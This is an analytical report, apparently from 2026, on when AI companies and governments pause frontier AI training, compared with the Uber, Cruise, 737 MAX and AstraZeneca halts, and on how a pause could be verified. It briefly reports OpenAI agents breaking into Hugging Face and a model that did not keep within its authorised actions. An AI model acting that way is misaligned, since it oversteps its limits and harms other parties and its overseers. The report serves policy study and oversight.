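The model makes the strong assumptions that there is one race with one winner, that teams choose their level of safety once, and that nobody can make them slow down. It also assumes that a disaster affects all the firms equally, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out. But the breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 embarrassed OpenAI much more than its rivals, which gave OpenAI a stronger reason for caution than a team in the model has. Real companies also release new AI models every few months, and Yeni Şafak observes that none of the leading paid services has stayed ahead for long, so coming second in one round rarely ruins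 a company. That could change if AI began to improve itself quickly and an early lead compounded. The assumption of a single winner therefore fits runaway progress better than it fits the market of 2026.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that players in its model race however large the shared catastrophe is. Investors facing large, uncertain losses usually do better to wait, but in this model the winner's advantage outweighs the benefit of waiting. The size of the catastrophe may fail to deter players partly because a company that holds back would still suffer a disaster caused by its rival.

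*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that competitors serve their own interests by racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people at most mental tasks. The paper argues that advocates of racing may overestimate the prize, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. If a pause encouraged rivals to slow down, it would set the company back less than the race model predicts. The record of 2026 offers some evidence on whether rivals respond this way.

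Rivals can also lower p, the risk that a pause prevents in the earlier example, because a rival might run the same risk a few weeks later. If a lone pause prevented only a tenth of the danger, its benefit to society would fall from $10 billion to $1 billion, which is less than its $2 billion cost. If three companies were the only source of the danger, pausing together would cost them $6 billion and prevent all of it, a $10 billion benefit, so society could reasonably want the joint pause but not the lone one.

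### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic made essentially this argument when it withdrew a promise to pause. Its original Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" (quoted in PC Gamer) if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 without that commitment. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) calls version 3.0 the policy's most significant update yet.

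The new policy, as quoted by Axios, states that if one developer paused while others moved ahead without strong safeguards, it could result in "a world that is less safe". Firstpost reports that the company also told Business Insider that "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation had influenced the decision.

Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in a blog post. It had hoped that its capability thresholds would show clearly when a model had become dangerous, but when models approached them, no one could be sure whether they had crossed. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that it was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and by the time such studies end, more powerful models are available. Anthropic also said it might be unable to meet the strictest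 security requirements alone, citing a report in which RAND called protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

In place of the pledge, Anthropic publishes a roadmap of safety goals. It grades its own progress toward these goals but does not treat them as hard commitments. It also publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances.

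*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, describes critics who see a broken commitment, some of whom concluded that no laboratory's safety promises are worth relying on. Anthropic's argument about a lone pause could be correct, but every company in a close race can use it, and if they all do, none of them will pause.

A clear rule made in advance also speeds up the response, because executives don't have to debate the principle during an emergency. Such a rule led OpenAI to restrict Astra quickly in August. But a rule tied to a threshold can still cause delay if nobody can tell when a model has crossed it, as Anthropic found. A company can also rewrite a voluntary rule when obeying it becomes expensive.

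### What rivals did while others slowed

OpenAI kept its largest training run on hold until 28 August. Meanwhile, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model whose weights anyone can download, on 10 August, and xAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August. Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash on 2 September and announced its new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, during OpenAI's second pause. 9to5Google reported that access to Argon was restricted at first, and thezvi wrote after Anthropic's October filing that the model was still in its evaluation period.

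These dates show that the pauses did not stop competitors from releasing models. They are weak evidence about whether competitors sped up to take advantage, because the companies must have trained most of these models before the pauses began. The companies that paused also kept releasing models, and OpenAI began rolling out Astra itself on 3 September.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported in September, though he implied that the industry as a whole had no need to slow down. No comparable training pause at Google or xAI is publicly known, but neither company would have had to announce one.

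### Why companies sometimes stop anyway

On 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI had good commercial reasons to release it. According to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), OpenAI told investors that its growth had accelerated after it launched the previous version, GPT-6 Astra.

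OpenAI's decision to hold back a release over a safety test is strong evidence that a laboratory will give up expected sales for such a reason. It is weaker evidence that a laboratory would halt its research, since OpenAI held back a release and could still sell the earlier Astra. A model that ignores its limits is also a poor product, so OpenAI may have had both safety and commercial reasons for the decision. Within weeks, thezvi was looking ahead to a version 6.2.

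Anthropic accepted a delay at an equally awkward time, shortly before the largest share offering in history. It postponed pre-training of its next model and disclosed this in the prospectus. Investors still paid $83 a share, above the planned range of $70 to $78, and the price rose 17% on the first day, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The offering shows that a company can disclose a delay of more than a month and still raise money easily, but not what investors thought of the delay itself. They may have expected it to cost little, or cared more about the company's growth. The Paypers reports that investors' valuations of Anthropic had fallen during October and November, but a briefing on the company's finances and a fall in technology shares could explain that.

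Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, investors can react to every delay. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* predicts that analysts may call Anthropic slow and too safe if OpenAI releases a stronger model first. But shareholders cannot easily force the company to speed up. thezvi explains that one special share gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, however many new shares the company issues. Investors therefore have little power to block a pause that the founders want or to demand one that they oppose.

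Employees can push a developer toward stopping or away from it. The listing will make thousands of them millionaires on paper, so they have reason to dislike anything that lowers the share price. They can also resign in protest, as Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, did in September after warning that AI could kill everyone. According to The State of AI, he had joined for the company's safety reputation and said that its safety work was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving. One resignation will not stop a training run, but managers know that losing many skilled researchers will slow a laboratory down.

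The same competition for staff can reward caution. Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic. In the passage quoted by thezvi, he says other companies almost always take more interest in a practice after a few candidates do this. If pausing became one of these practices, better recruitment would make up for part of what a developer lost by pausing. Amodei has an interest in telling this story, and he offers no figures.

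Legal liability also gives a company a reason to stop. A developer that expects to pay for the harm it causes must count other people's losses as its own, which raises L in the formula. Amodei wants any new AI law to leave this liability intact, so that a company could not escape a lawsuit merely by showing it had followed the rules. But courts cannot collect more than a company has. In the example, even a developer certain to pay would lose at most $1.5 trillion of the $10 trillion. Liability therefore works best for disasters a company could survive, such as a break-in at another firm, and much less well for the worst ones.

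### Whether calls for a slowdown serve the leading companies

David Sacks, the Trump adviser, has accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture agenda", meaning it uses safety rules to slow its rivals. Anthropic rejects the charge. Fortune (2026) noted that the company issued its June warning about self-improving AI about a week after it filed confidentially for its share offering, and that some observers suspected it of stirring up hype.

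Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a more careful version of the argument. He thinks Amodei sincerely believes what he writes, but says the proposals all benefit Anthropic, which would like the government to require everyone to do the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. He adds that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public".

Whether a slowdown helps the leading company depends on how the slowdown is designed. The leader would keep its lead if every company stopped at once, but other companies could catch up if the limit applied only to the most capable models. Large companies could also afford audits more easily than small ones.

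According to thezvi, Anthropic struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026 and then regained the best model with Opus 5.5. Amodei published his first essay on pacing during the weak quarter and his second after the recovery, so he did not call for a slowdown only when his company was ahead. But a company that is behind also gains from slowing the leader, so the timing does not rule out self-interest.

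He opposes a federal law that would stop states from passing stricter safety rules, and he wants companies to remain liable in court. A company seeking protection from regulation would normally want the opposite on both. However, thezvi reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own but will not pace its development unless the whole industry does.

The charge is therefore partly right, because Amodei's proposals would probably burden Anthropic less than some rivals. That does not make his warnings false, and METR's finding that research at Anthropic had sped up rests on internal data as well as the company's word. But the suspicion can slow a government's response, because officials depend on developers for early warning, and those who think a warning is a sales pitch will want other evidence before they act.

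### Why a government may hold back

In principle a government's interests are closer to society's, since it cares about losses that no company would have to pay for. But a halt has costs that a company might ignore. Suppose officials value staying ahead of China at $1 trillion and think halting an American company would raise the chance of losing that lead by one percentage point. That adds $10 billion to the $2 billion cost in the earlier example. Officials who accepted these invented figures would let the work continue, even though they counted the full $10 trillion loss.

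The longer a halt lasts, the more it would help China. Yeni Şafak cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that openly downloadable models, including some of the best Chinese ones, trail the leading closed models by about four months. If the developers of the open models kept their pace, a one-week halt would use up about 6% of that lead, and a 60-day halt would use up half. Fear of China is therefore a weak reason to refuse a brief emergency stop, but a more serious reason to refuse a long one.

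Amodei objects to a pause partly because authoritarian states might build the most powerful AI first. But he also thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and can restrain China in other ways, such as by limiting its access to chips. thezvi believes the American lead is larger than Amodei thinks it is.

Countries can be caught in the same race as companies, with more hostility between them. But *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A government that feared a disaster enough would want to stop even if it distrusted its rivals, as long as it could expect them to stop too.

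President Trump has publicly opposed slowing AI development. He said on 26 September that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", and three days later he vowed never to "stifle" AI, CBS News and the Associated Press reported. Earlier that month, according to Axios, he had said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. An official who wanted to order a halt would have to persuade him, which could take longer than drafting the order. The June shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shows that his administration can still act against a company when officials see a threat to national security.

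On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. According to NDTV Profit, Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The accord may help a company notice a problem sooner, but it gives officials no power to make the company stop.

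Politicians may also hesitate because a halt could cause large financial losses. AI has become a key driver of the US economy, according to CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing*. Khaleej Times cites an estimate that by the end of the year, index-tracking funds, which hold many people's savings, will buy up to 30% of the shares Anthropic offered. If a halt cut Anthropic's value by a tenth, shareholders would lose about $150 billion, and some of them would be voters who had never chosen to invest in AI. People would see these losses the same day, but they would not see a disaster that the halt had prevented.

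These motives can change with an election. Before Anthropic's listing, investors worried that a Democratic-led Congress might crack down on AI in 2027, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*. A new Congress would still need time to pass a law, and Trump could veto it.

### Quarrels with Anthropic and the risk of misuse

The administration was in conflict with Anthropic before the June order. The company had refused to lift restrictions on how the Pentagon could use its models. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), citing the prospectus, reports that in February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the models, and the Defense Department labelled the company a supply-chain risk to national security. Two days after the June shutdown, department head Pete Hegseth boasted that it had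 thrown Anthropic out of its building "forever", according to Fortune (2026).

The Commerce Department sent the order and gave security reasons, so Hegseth's post does not prove that officials acted out of hostility. But the quarrel makes their motives harder to judge. A government might act faster against a company it dislikes than against one it favours, regardless of the danger.

Five weeks after the shutdown, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The June order to Anthropic concerned a disputed flaw in its safeguards, while OpenAI's agents had actually attacked another company, yet there is no public record of a comparable order to OpenAI. The two cases differ too much to show that the government favoured OpenAI. The export rules that officials had used against Anthropic suited a product available to foreigners better than an unreleased research prototype, and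 OpenAI had already begun to stop its own tests.

Fear that officials will misuse a power to stop AI work can weaken oversight even if nobody has yet misused it. According to CNA, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its positions on AI safety could expose it to political backlash or "disproportionate regulatory action". A company that expects officials to exploit bad news may report less of it, so the government would notice dangers later. Legislators may also refuse to create a power to halt AI work if they think a future administration could use it against critics. Clear criteria and a quick appeal would reduce this fear, but the Commerce Department offered neither when it lifted the June controls.

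### No known order to halt training

There is no public record of a government ordering a company to stop training in response to the incidents of July to November 2026. American officials investigated instead. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach, and an official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating several laboratories. Axios reported that the commission's investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach.

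Officials may have been unwilling to order a halt, or may have had no law that clearly allowed one. They may also have seen no need, because OpenAI paused its frontier work twice and told the White House in August that it planned to delay Astra. Officials could also have issued a secret order or made an informal request without the public learning of it. Each time, the companies had stopped some of the work before the government had to decide, so how long officials would have taken to halt a training run if a developer had refused to stop it cannot be known from the record.

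## Who stopped first in aviation, self-driving cars and vaccine trials

Other industries have a longer record than AI of accidents after which either the company or a regulator could have halted the work. In the four cases below, Uber and AstraZeneca stopped before any regulator ordered them to, while Cruise and Boeing acted only after a government intervened.

| Case | Trigger | Company's first stop | First binding order | Restart |
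|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | Test car kills a pedestrian, 18 March 2018 | 19 March | Arizona, 26 March | 20 December 2018, on one short route |
| Cruise | Driverless taxi drags a pedestrian, 2 October 2023 | 27 October | California, 24 October | Tests with safety drivers in 2024; the driverless service never returned |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Crashes on 29 October 2018 and 10 March 2019 | 13 March 2019 (a recommendation) | China, 11 March; United States, 13 March | US ban lifted 18 November 2020; Chinese flights from January 2023 |
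| AstraZeneca | Volunteer's unexplained illness, early September 2020 | 6 September | India, 11 September | UK, 12 September; United States, 23 October |

### Uber stopped a week before Arizona's order

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary, but she was looking at her phone. Uber stopped testing on public roads in all its centres the next day, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

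Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, suspended Uber's testing in the state on 26 March. In his letter, quoted in FOX 10 Phoenix's *Governor directs ADOT to suspend Uber's ability to test autonomous cars*, he cited a police video of the crash and described the video as disturbing. By then Uber had no self-driving tests under way.

Uber was much slower to act on the warning signs before the crash. Between April 2017 and February 2018, its managers caught 18 of these operators breaking the rule against using phones. During the same period, the company cut the crew of each car from two people to one, which let it run more cars. It also disabled Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's system was driving, and relied on the operator to brake in an emergency. Counted from the first phone violations, Uber's response took close to a year instead of a day.

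Arizona was unlikely to notice any of this because it did not require companies to apply before testing. The NTSB listed the state's insufficient oversight among the factors that contributed to the crash.

The order did take away Uber's choice of when to return to Arizona. Uber pulled out of the state in May, cutting about 300 jobs, according to KQED. Insurance Journal's *Uber Disabled Brake of Self-Driving Car in Arizona Fatal Crash* (2018) reports that Pittsburgh's mayor also wanted a full federal investigation and Uber's agreement to his demands before he would welcome the cars back. Uber restarted there nine months after the crash, on a one-mile loop at up to 25 mph, with two people in each car and Volvo's emergency braking switched on.

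### Cruise's leaders knew within hours and kept driving

Cruise, a company mostly owned by General Motors, sold driverless taxi rides in San Francisco. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

The best account of what the company knew is a report by its law firm, Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. At 3:45 the next morning, an engineer worked out from the car's data that it had probably moved with the woman trapped beneath it. By 6:25, about nine hours after the crash, the chief operating officer was discussing the movement with other senior leaders. Shortly after noon, safety and engineering staff asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. The chief executive, Kyle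 Vogt, and the chief operating officer decided that the data did not justify grounding the fleet. Cruise's leaders kept the cars running even though the warning had reached them the same day, whereas at OpenAI in July 2026 the most important warning never reached the leaders who could have acted on it.

Cruise briefed several regulators on 3 October, and they later disputed what it had shown them. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Order of Suspension* (2023) states that the footage ended when the car first stopped and that Cruise did not mention any further movement. Quinn Emanuel concluded that staff had played or tried to play the full video and that a poor internet connection may have hidden the crucial part, but accepted that nobody had pointed out the dragging. City police, fire and transport officials saw the video without interruption that afternoon and immediately asked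 why the car had moved again.

The law firm's version warrants caution. Smith (2024) notes in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that the firm's clients included Cruise and General Motors, and that the report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions. The firm also interviewed no regulators. It found no proof that Cruise had meant to mislead them, but Cruise later admitted to a criminal charge of giving the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, a false record with intent to influence its investigation. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, Cruise left the dragging out of its first written report and did not correct the omission in another report ten days after the crash. It agreed to pay $500,000. Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023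 Crash* reports that NHTSA had already fined the company $1.5 million.

California took 22 days after the crash to suspend Cruise's driverless permits. The DMV received the full video on 13 October, 11 days after the crash, and issued the suspension 11 days later. Carrying out the order took far less time. According to KQED, Cruise learned of it at about 10:30 in the morning and said it would stop all its driverless cars in San Francisco. State rules let the DMV suspend a permit immediately, even if the company requests a hearing. Since the DMV already had the authority to act, the delay came from getting information and reaching a decision.

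Three days after the order, Cruise told NHTSA that it was pausing driverless operations everywhere, including in other states, where California had no authority. It called the decision proactive, although NHTSA had opened its own investigation on 16 October. In November it recalled the driving systems of 950 cars. Cruise resumed some driving with people behind the wheel in 2024, but General Motors stopped funding the taxi business that December.

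### The 737 MAX flew for 132 days between its crashes

A new Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. The aircraft had an automatic system, MCAS, that could push its nose down. On 7 November the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, issued an emergency directive warning that faulty sensor readings could put the aircraft into a dive, according to Business Jet Traveler. Neither Boeing nor the FAA asked airlines to stop flying the 737 MAX.

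An FAA analysis from December 2018, which a House committee made public a year later, estimated that the MAX fleet would suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the fault in MCAS. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The FAA had also approved the MAX without knowing everything about it. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about MCAS.

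On 10 March 2019, a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. Ethiopian Airlines stopped flying the model and other carriers followed, according to Loyola University Chicago's *Grounding*. On 11 March, before anyone had read the flight recorders, China's aviation authority ordered Chinese airlines to ground it. More than 40 countries had banned the model by the time the United States acted, according to MIT Technology Review's *An emergency order has now grounded Boeing 737 Max jets*.

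The FAA's acting head announced on 12 March that the agency had no basis for grounding the Boeing 737 MAX. President Trump called for a grounding the next day and the FAA ordered it, as The Regulatory Review's *The Grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2019) recounts. The agency said wreckage and refined satellite data had revealed similarities between the two crashes. The same day, Boeing recommended that airlines stop flying all 371 aircraft worldwide, while saying it still had "full confidence" in the model. Boeing could not ground aircraft it had sold, so a recommendation was its strongest voluntary option, but it could have made one months earlier.

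China grounded the MAX two days before the United States, mostly because the two countries applied different standards of proof. Chinese officials considered the loss of two new aircraft in five months reason enough, whereas the FAA wanted physical evidence that the crashes had a common cause. China also had less to lose, since the MAX was an American product that the FAA had certified. China was slower to let the aircraft fly again. The FAA lifted its ban after a 20-month review, but Chinese airlines did not carry passengers on the MAX again until January 2023.

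### AstraZeneca stopped under rules it already had

The sponsor of a large vaccine trial normally writes down in advance what should happen if a volunteer falls seriously ill. An independent board of doctors and statisticians monitors the safety data. In a blinded trial, the volunteers and usually the company's managers do not know who received the vaccine, but the board can find out. People outside the company can therefore know more about a possible danger than its executives, which was never true at Cruise or Boeing.

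In early September 2020, a British volunteer in the trial of AstraZeneca and Oxford University's COVID-19 vaccine developed an unexplained illness. AstraZeneca paused vaccination in all its trials, although a single case among thousands of volunteers could easily have been chance. It called the pause "a routine action which has to happen" after such an illness. AstraZeneca later dated the pause to 6 September, though Science News' *Here’s what pausing the AstraZeneca-Oxford coronavirus vaccine trial really means* puts it on 8 September.

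AstraZeneca had good rules for stopping its trial, but it was not open about having stopped. The health news site STAT broke the story on 8 September, according to Scientific American's *Scientists React to Halt of Leading Coronavirus Vaccine Trial*, and AstraZeneca confirmed it only afterwards. BioPharma-Reporter's *AstraZeneca pauses COVID-19 vaccine trials ‘to allow review of safety data’* (2020) noted that the company at first gave no details of the illness. Its chief executive also confirmed that the trial had stopped once before, in July, when a volunteer developed neurological symptoms. POZ reports that doctors diagnosed multiple sclerosis and judged it unrelated to the vaccine. Stopping on weak evidence leads to some false alarms like this one.

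The rules did not bind everyone testing the vaccine. The Serum Institute of India, which was running its own trial under licence, carried on at first. India's drug regulator demanded an explanation on 9 September. The institute paused its trial the next day, and the regulator formally ordered it to stop recruiting on 11 September.

AstraZeneca could pause all its trials on its own, but it needed regulators' agreement to restart them. Britain's regulator cleared the trial to resume on 12 September, six days after the pause. India gave permission on 15 September, and Japan's trial resumed in early October. The US Food and Drug Administration, considering the same illness as the other regulators, took until 23 October, 47 days after the pause. Pfizer and Moderna continued their trials in the meantime, so the long American halt delayed AstraZeneca relative to its competitors.

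### When companies stop first

Four cases are too few to show how often companies stop themselves, especially since all four were chosen because the halt became public. They do suggest some conditions that make a voluntary stop more likely.

Uber and AstraZeneca halted tests of products they were not yet selling, whereas Cruise and Boeing had paying customers. Anthropic followed the same pattern in 2026, when it stopped its own cybersecurity tests the day it found signs of trouble but kept Fable 5 on sale until the government intervened. Money may not be the whole explanation, because a company that can blame somebody else also has an easy reason to continue. Uber's car had plainly killed someone, while another driver had started Cruise's accident in San Francisco. Cruise's leaders concentrated on proving this to journalists and regulators, and gave too little attention to what their own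 car had done next.

Under AstraZeneca's advance rules, an unexplained illness was enough to stop the trial, and nobody had to show first that the vaccine was dangerous. At Cruise, the staff who raised the question of grounding the fleet had to persuade executives that the evidence justified it. OpenAI's 30-minute rule of August 2026 shifts the burden of proof in the same direction as AstraZeneca's rules. A routine pause is also less embarrassing because it does not imply an admission of fault.

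But written rules only help if people follow them. Cruise had a playbook for serious incidents, and one employee told Quinn Emanuel that staff had abandoned it that night because it took too much manual work. In a vaccine trial, an outside board and several regulators expect to see the safety data, so a company would find it much harder to skip the procedure quietly. Independent evidence might also have spared California most of the 11 days it spent waiting for Cruise's full video.

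A government order can still matter after a company has already stopped, because the government then decides when the company can restart. California would not restore Cruise's permits until Cruise had met the state's conditions, and the FAA kept the MAX grounded for 20 months. OpenAI, by contrast, decided for itself in October 2026 that its new safeguards were good enough to resume training.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

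People outside a data center can't easily tell whether an AI training run has stopped, whereas anyone at an airport can see that an aircraft is grounded.

The regulators in these cases also had powers that no US agency has over AI training. The companies needed permits, certificates or approvals to operate, so officials could stop them by withdrawing permission, which the companies then had to earn back. California's regulator already had this power when it acted in 22 days. A government that first had to find a legal basis would probably take longer on the same evidence.

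Each extra day of 737 MAX flights carried roughly the same risk as the day before, so waiting a week to ground the planes was about seven times as dangerous as waiting a day. With self-improving AI, each day of delay could be more dangerous than the last.

Finally, dozens of airlines and governments grounded the MAX in their own fleets and airspace while the FAA hesitated, which put pressure on the FAA to follow. Foreign regulators have no comparable way to stop an American company from training a model in an American data centre. If the developer and Washington both hesitate, the training will probably continue.

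## How outsiders can tell whether a pause is real

OpenAI did not publish the dates of its two-week training pause in the summer of 2026, but two outside researchers were probably at the company for part of it. METR and Redwood Research each sent one person from 21 July to 11 August, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. If the pause began after 20 July, they were there for at least a week of it. But they were there to look for weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring, not to check which runs had stopped.

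### What the word "pause" leaves open

None of the 2026 pauses stopped all work at a company, and the announcements' wording made it hard to tell how much continued. OpenAI's two-week pause covered RL on the latest models it meant to release. Taken literally, that excludes pre-training and RL on older models or research prototypes, although OpenAI restricted some of this work separately. The companies also set some of the limits themselves. OpenAI had written the security standard that determined which Astra work stopped, and Anthropic chose which of its RL environments counted as higher-risk.

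Amodei's call for "pacing" can also sound like a pause, although it lets training continue.

A claim of a pause that outsiders could test would name the models, the kinds of work, the sites, the starting time and any exceptions. For example, a company could state that from noon on 3 August no job at any site would change the weights of a named model, and no employee would use that model for research. A record of a single job that changed the weights could disprove this. A statement that the company has "paused frontier training" is much harder to disprove, because the company can decide afterwards what counts as frontier.

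| Question | Evidence that would help | How the answer could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Did the named runs stop? | Job records, time of the last checkpoint | The run continues under another name or at another site |
| Did computing power move to other research? | Chip use by project, before and during the pause | Staff relabel a project |
| Did models still help to build successors? | Records of internal use and code changes | Researchers switch to a slightly older model |
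| When did work resume? | A dated notice, with job records to support it | Work restarts in small pieces that nobody announces |

The purpose of a pause determines whether it matters that computing power has moved. Suppose a developer uses 40% of its chips for one RL run, 30% for research experiments and 30% for customers. If it stops the run and gives those chips to the researchers, they have more than twice as much computing power for experiments. That is acceptable if the run itself was the danger, but if the pause was meant to slow runaway progress, it may have sped that progress up.

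### Records of what the computers did

The times in the next table are estimates, and they assume that the company and the inspectors agreed on access beforehand.

| Check | Time to a first answer | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Hours to days | In use, with a limited scope |
| Outside auditors | Weeks to months | Promised, without a common standard |
| Cloud and cluster records | Hours to days | Records exist, but outsiders rarely see them |
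| Electricity use | Minutes | Possible, but crude |
| Checks built into chips | Minutes to days | Proposal |
| Whistleblowers | Unpredictable | In use, at some risk to the employee |
| Share prospectuses | Months | In use, but rare |

**Cluster records** are the most direct evidence. The software that assigns jobs to a cluster logs which job ran on which chips and when, so someone with the logs from every site could confirm within hours that a named run had ended. They could also check whether the declared jobs account for all the available computing time. A company with 100,000 chips has 33.6 million chip-hours available in two weeks. If the declared jobs and known idle time add up to only 31 million, the missing 2.6 million are enough to run about 7,700 chips for the full two weeks. Faults and gaps between jobs would explain some of the difference, so a dishonest company could pass off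 some hidden computing as ordinary losses. The company could also label a forbidden job as a permitted one, so inspectors would need to look inside some of the jobs.

Cloud providers keep their own records of which machines a customer rented and how much data moved between them. A developer can't easily alter these records, but they show less about what each job was for than the developer's own records do. A provider may also have reasons to protect its customer, as Amazon might because of its stake in Anthropic.

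**Electricity use** is easy to measure from outside. In a large pre-training run, tens of thousands of chips switch in unison between calculating and exchanging results. Calculating takes much more power, so the site's demand rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse et al., 2025) warned that these swings could damage the grid and described ways to smooth them. Smoothing would also make a run harder to recognise, even if nobody intended to hide it. Reinforcement learning is harder still to identify because the model spends much of the run attempting tasks, which looks much like serving customers. A sharp fall in a site's power use is good evidence that computing there has stopped, but steady use doesn't show what the chips are doing.

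**Checks built into chips** could answer that question more directly. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they are working on. The developer would keep a record of its training, and inspectors would rerun short sections to see whether snapshots from a sample of chips matched it. If a hidden run used a fraction f of the chips and inspectors picked k chips at random, their chance of picking at least one from the hidden run would be

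1 − (1 − f)^k

If a training run uses 1% of a company's chips, inspectors who check 300 chips at random have about a 95% chance of picking at least one chip used in the run, even if the company owns a million chips. But sampling cannot find chips that the company never declared.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) identified six largely independent approaches to verification, including security features inside chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. It found that many of the technologies had yet to be built or tested against attack. An inspector checking a pause in 2026 would have to rely mainly on people and ordinary records.

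### Employees and legally binding statements

A company would struggle to fake a pause without some employees finding out, because they are likely to notice when a large run stops or restarts. They might not tell anyone, though. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in the autumn, apparently over sharing information during an outside safety collaboration. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi does not claim to know whether the firings were justified but thinks they may discourage others from talking. Better security can also mean fewer witnesses, as with Anthropic's highly restricted clusters, which make its models harder to steal but let fewer employees see what runs on them.

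California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks, and it forbids materially false statements about how a company manages those risks. A false claim to have paused for safety might break that rule. In large securities fraud cases, the US Securities and Exchange Commission also pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects.

Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue a company over a materially false statement in its share prospectus without proving intent to deceive. Anthropic took on this risk when it disclosed its pre-training delay there. But lawyers decide what is important enough to include, and most pauses would end before they appeared in a prospectus. OpenAI was private during its 2026 pauses and had no prospectus to file.

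Outsiders can learn more through a lawsuit, because a plaintiff can demand internal records through the court. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The state could request OpenAI's records, perhaps including the job logs from the summer. Getting them usually takes months, so they might eventually show what OpenAI stopped in August but could not confirm a pause while it was happening.

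### What auditors do under the White House Accord

In September, six companies agreed to outside audits under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces the main clauses. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and deployment, and to have an internal team check that its controls work. An independent auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". A board committee at each company receives the reports and must make sure any problems are fixed.

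None of these four layers concerns pauses or the pace of development. A company could pass the audit while training at full speed, or after quietly ending a pause, as long as its safeguards worked. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord creates no common auditor and specifies no single testing method. The companies will meet to develop standards themselves, and the accord says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

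*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposed four levels of assurance for audits, from a time-limited audit to continuous checks that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditors. A government would want an audit near the top of that scale before relying on it to enforce a halt.

### What embedded evaluators have delivered

An embedded evaluator is an independent assessor who works inside an AI company with nearly the same access as an employee. On 12 September, Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting such evaluators and called this the key step for the "verifiability" of any promise about pacing. He compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged the same day that OpenAI would do the same.

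Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or details of the models' architecture.

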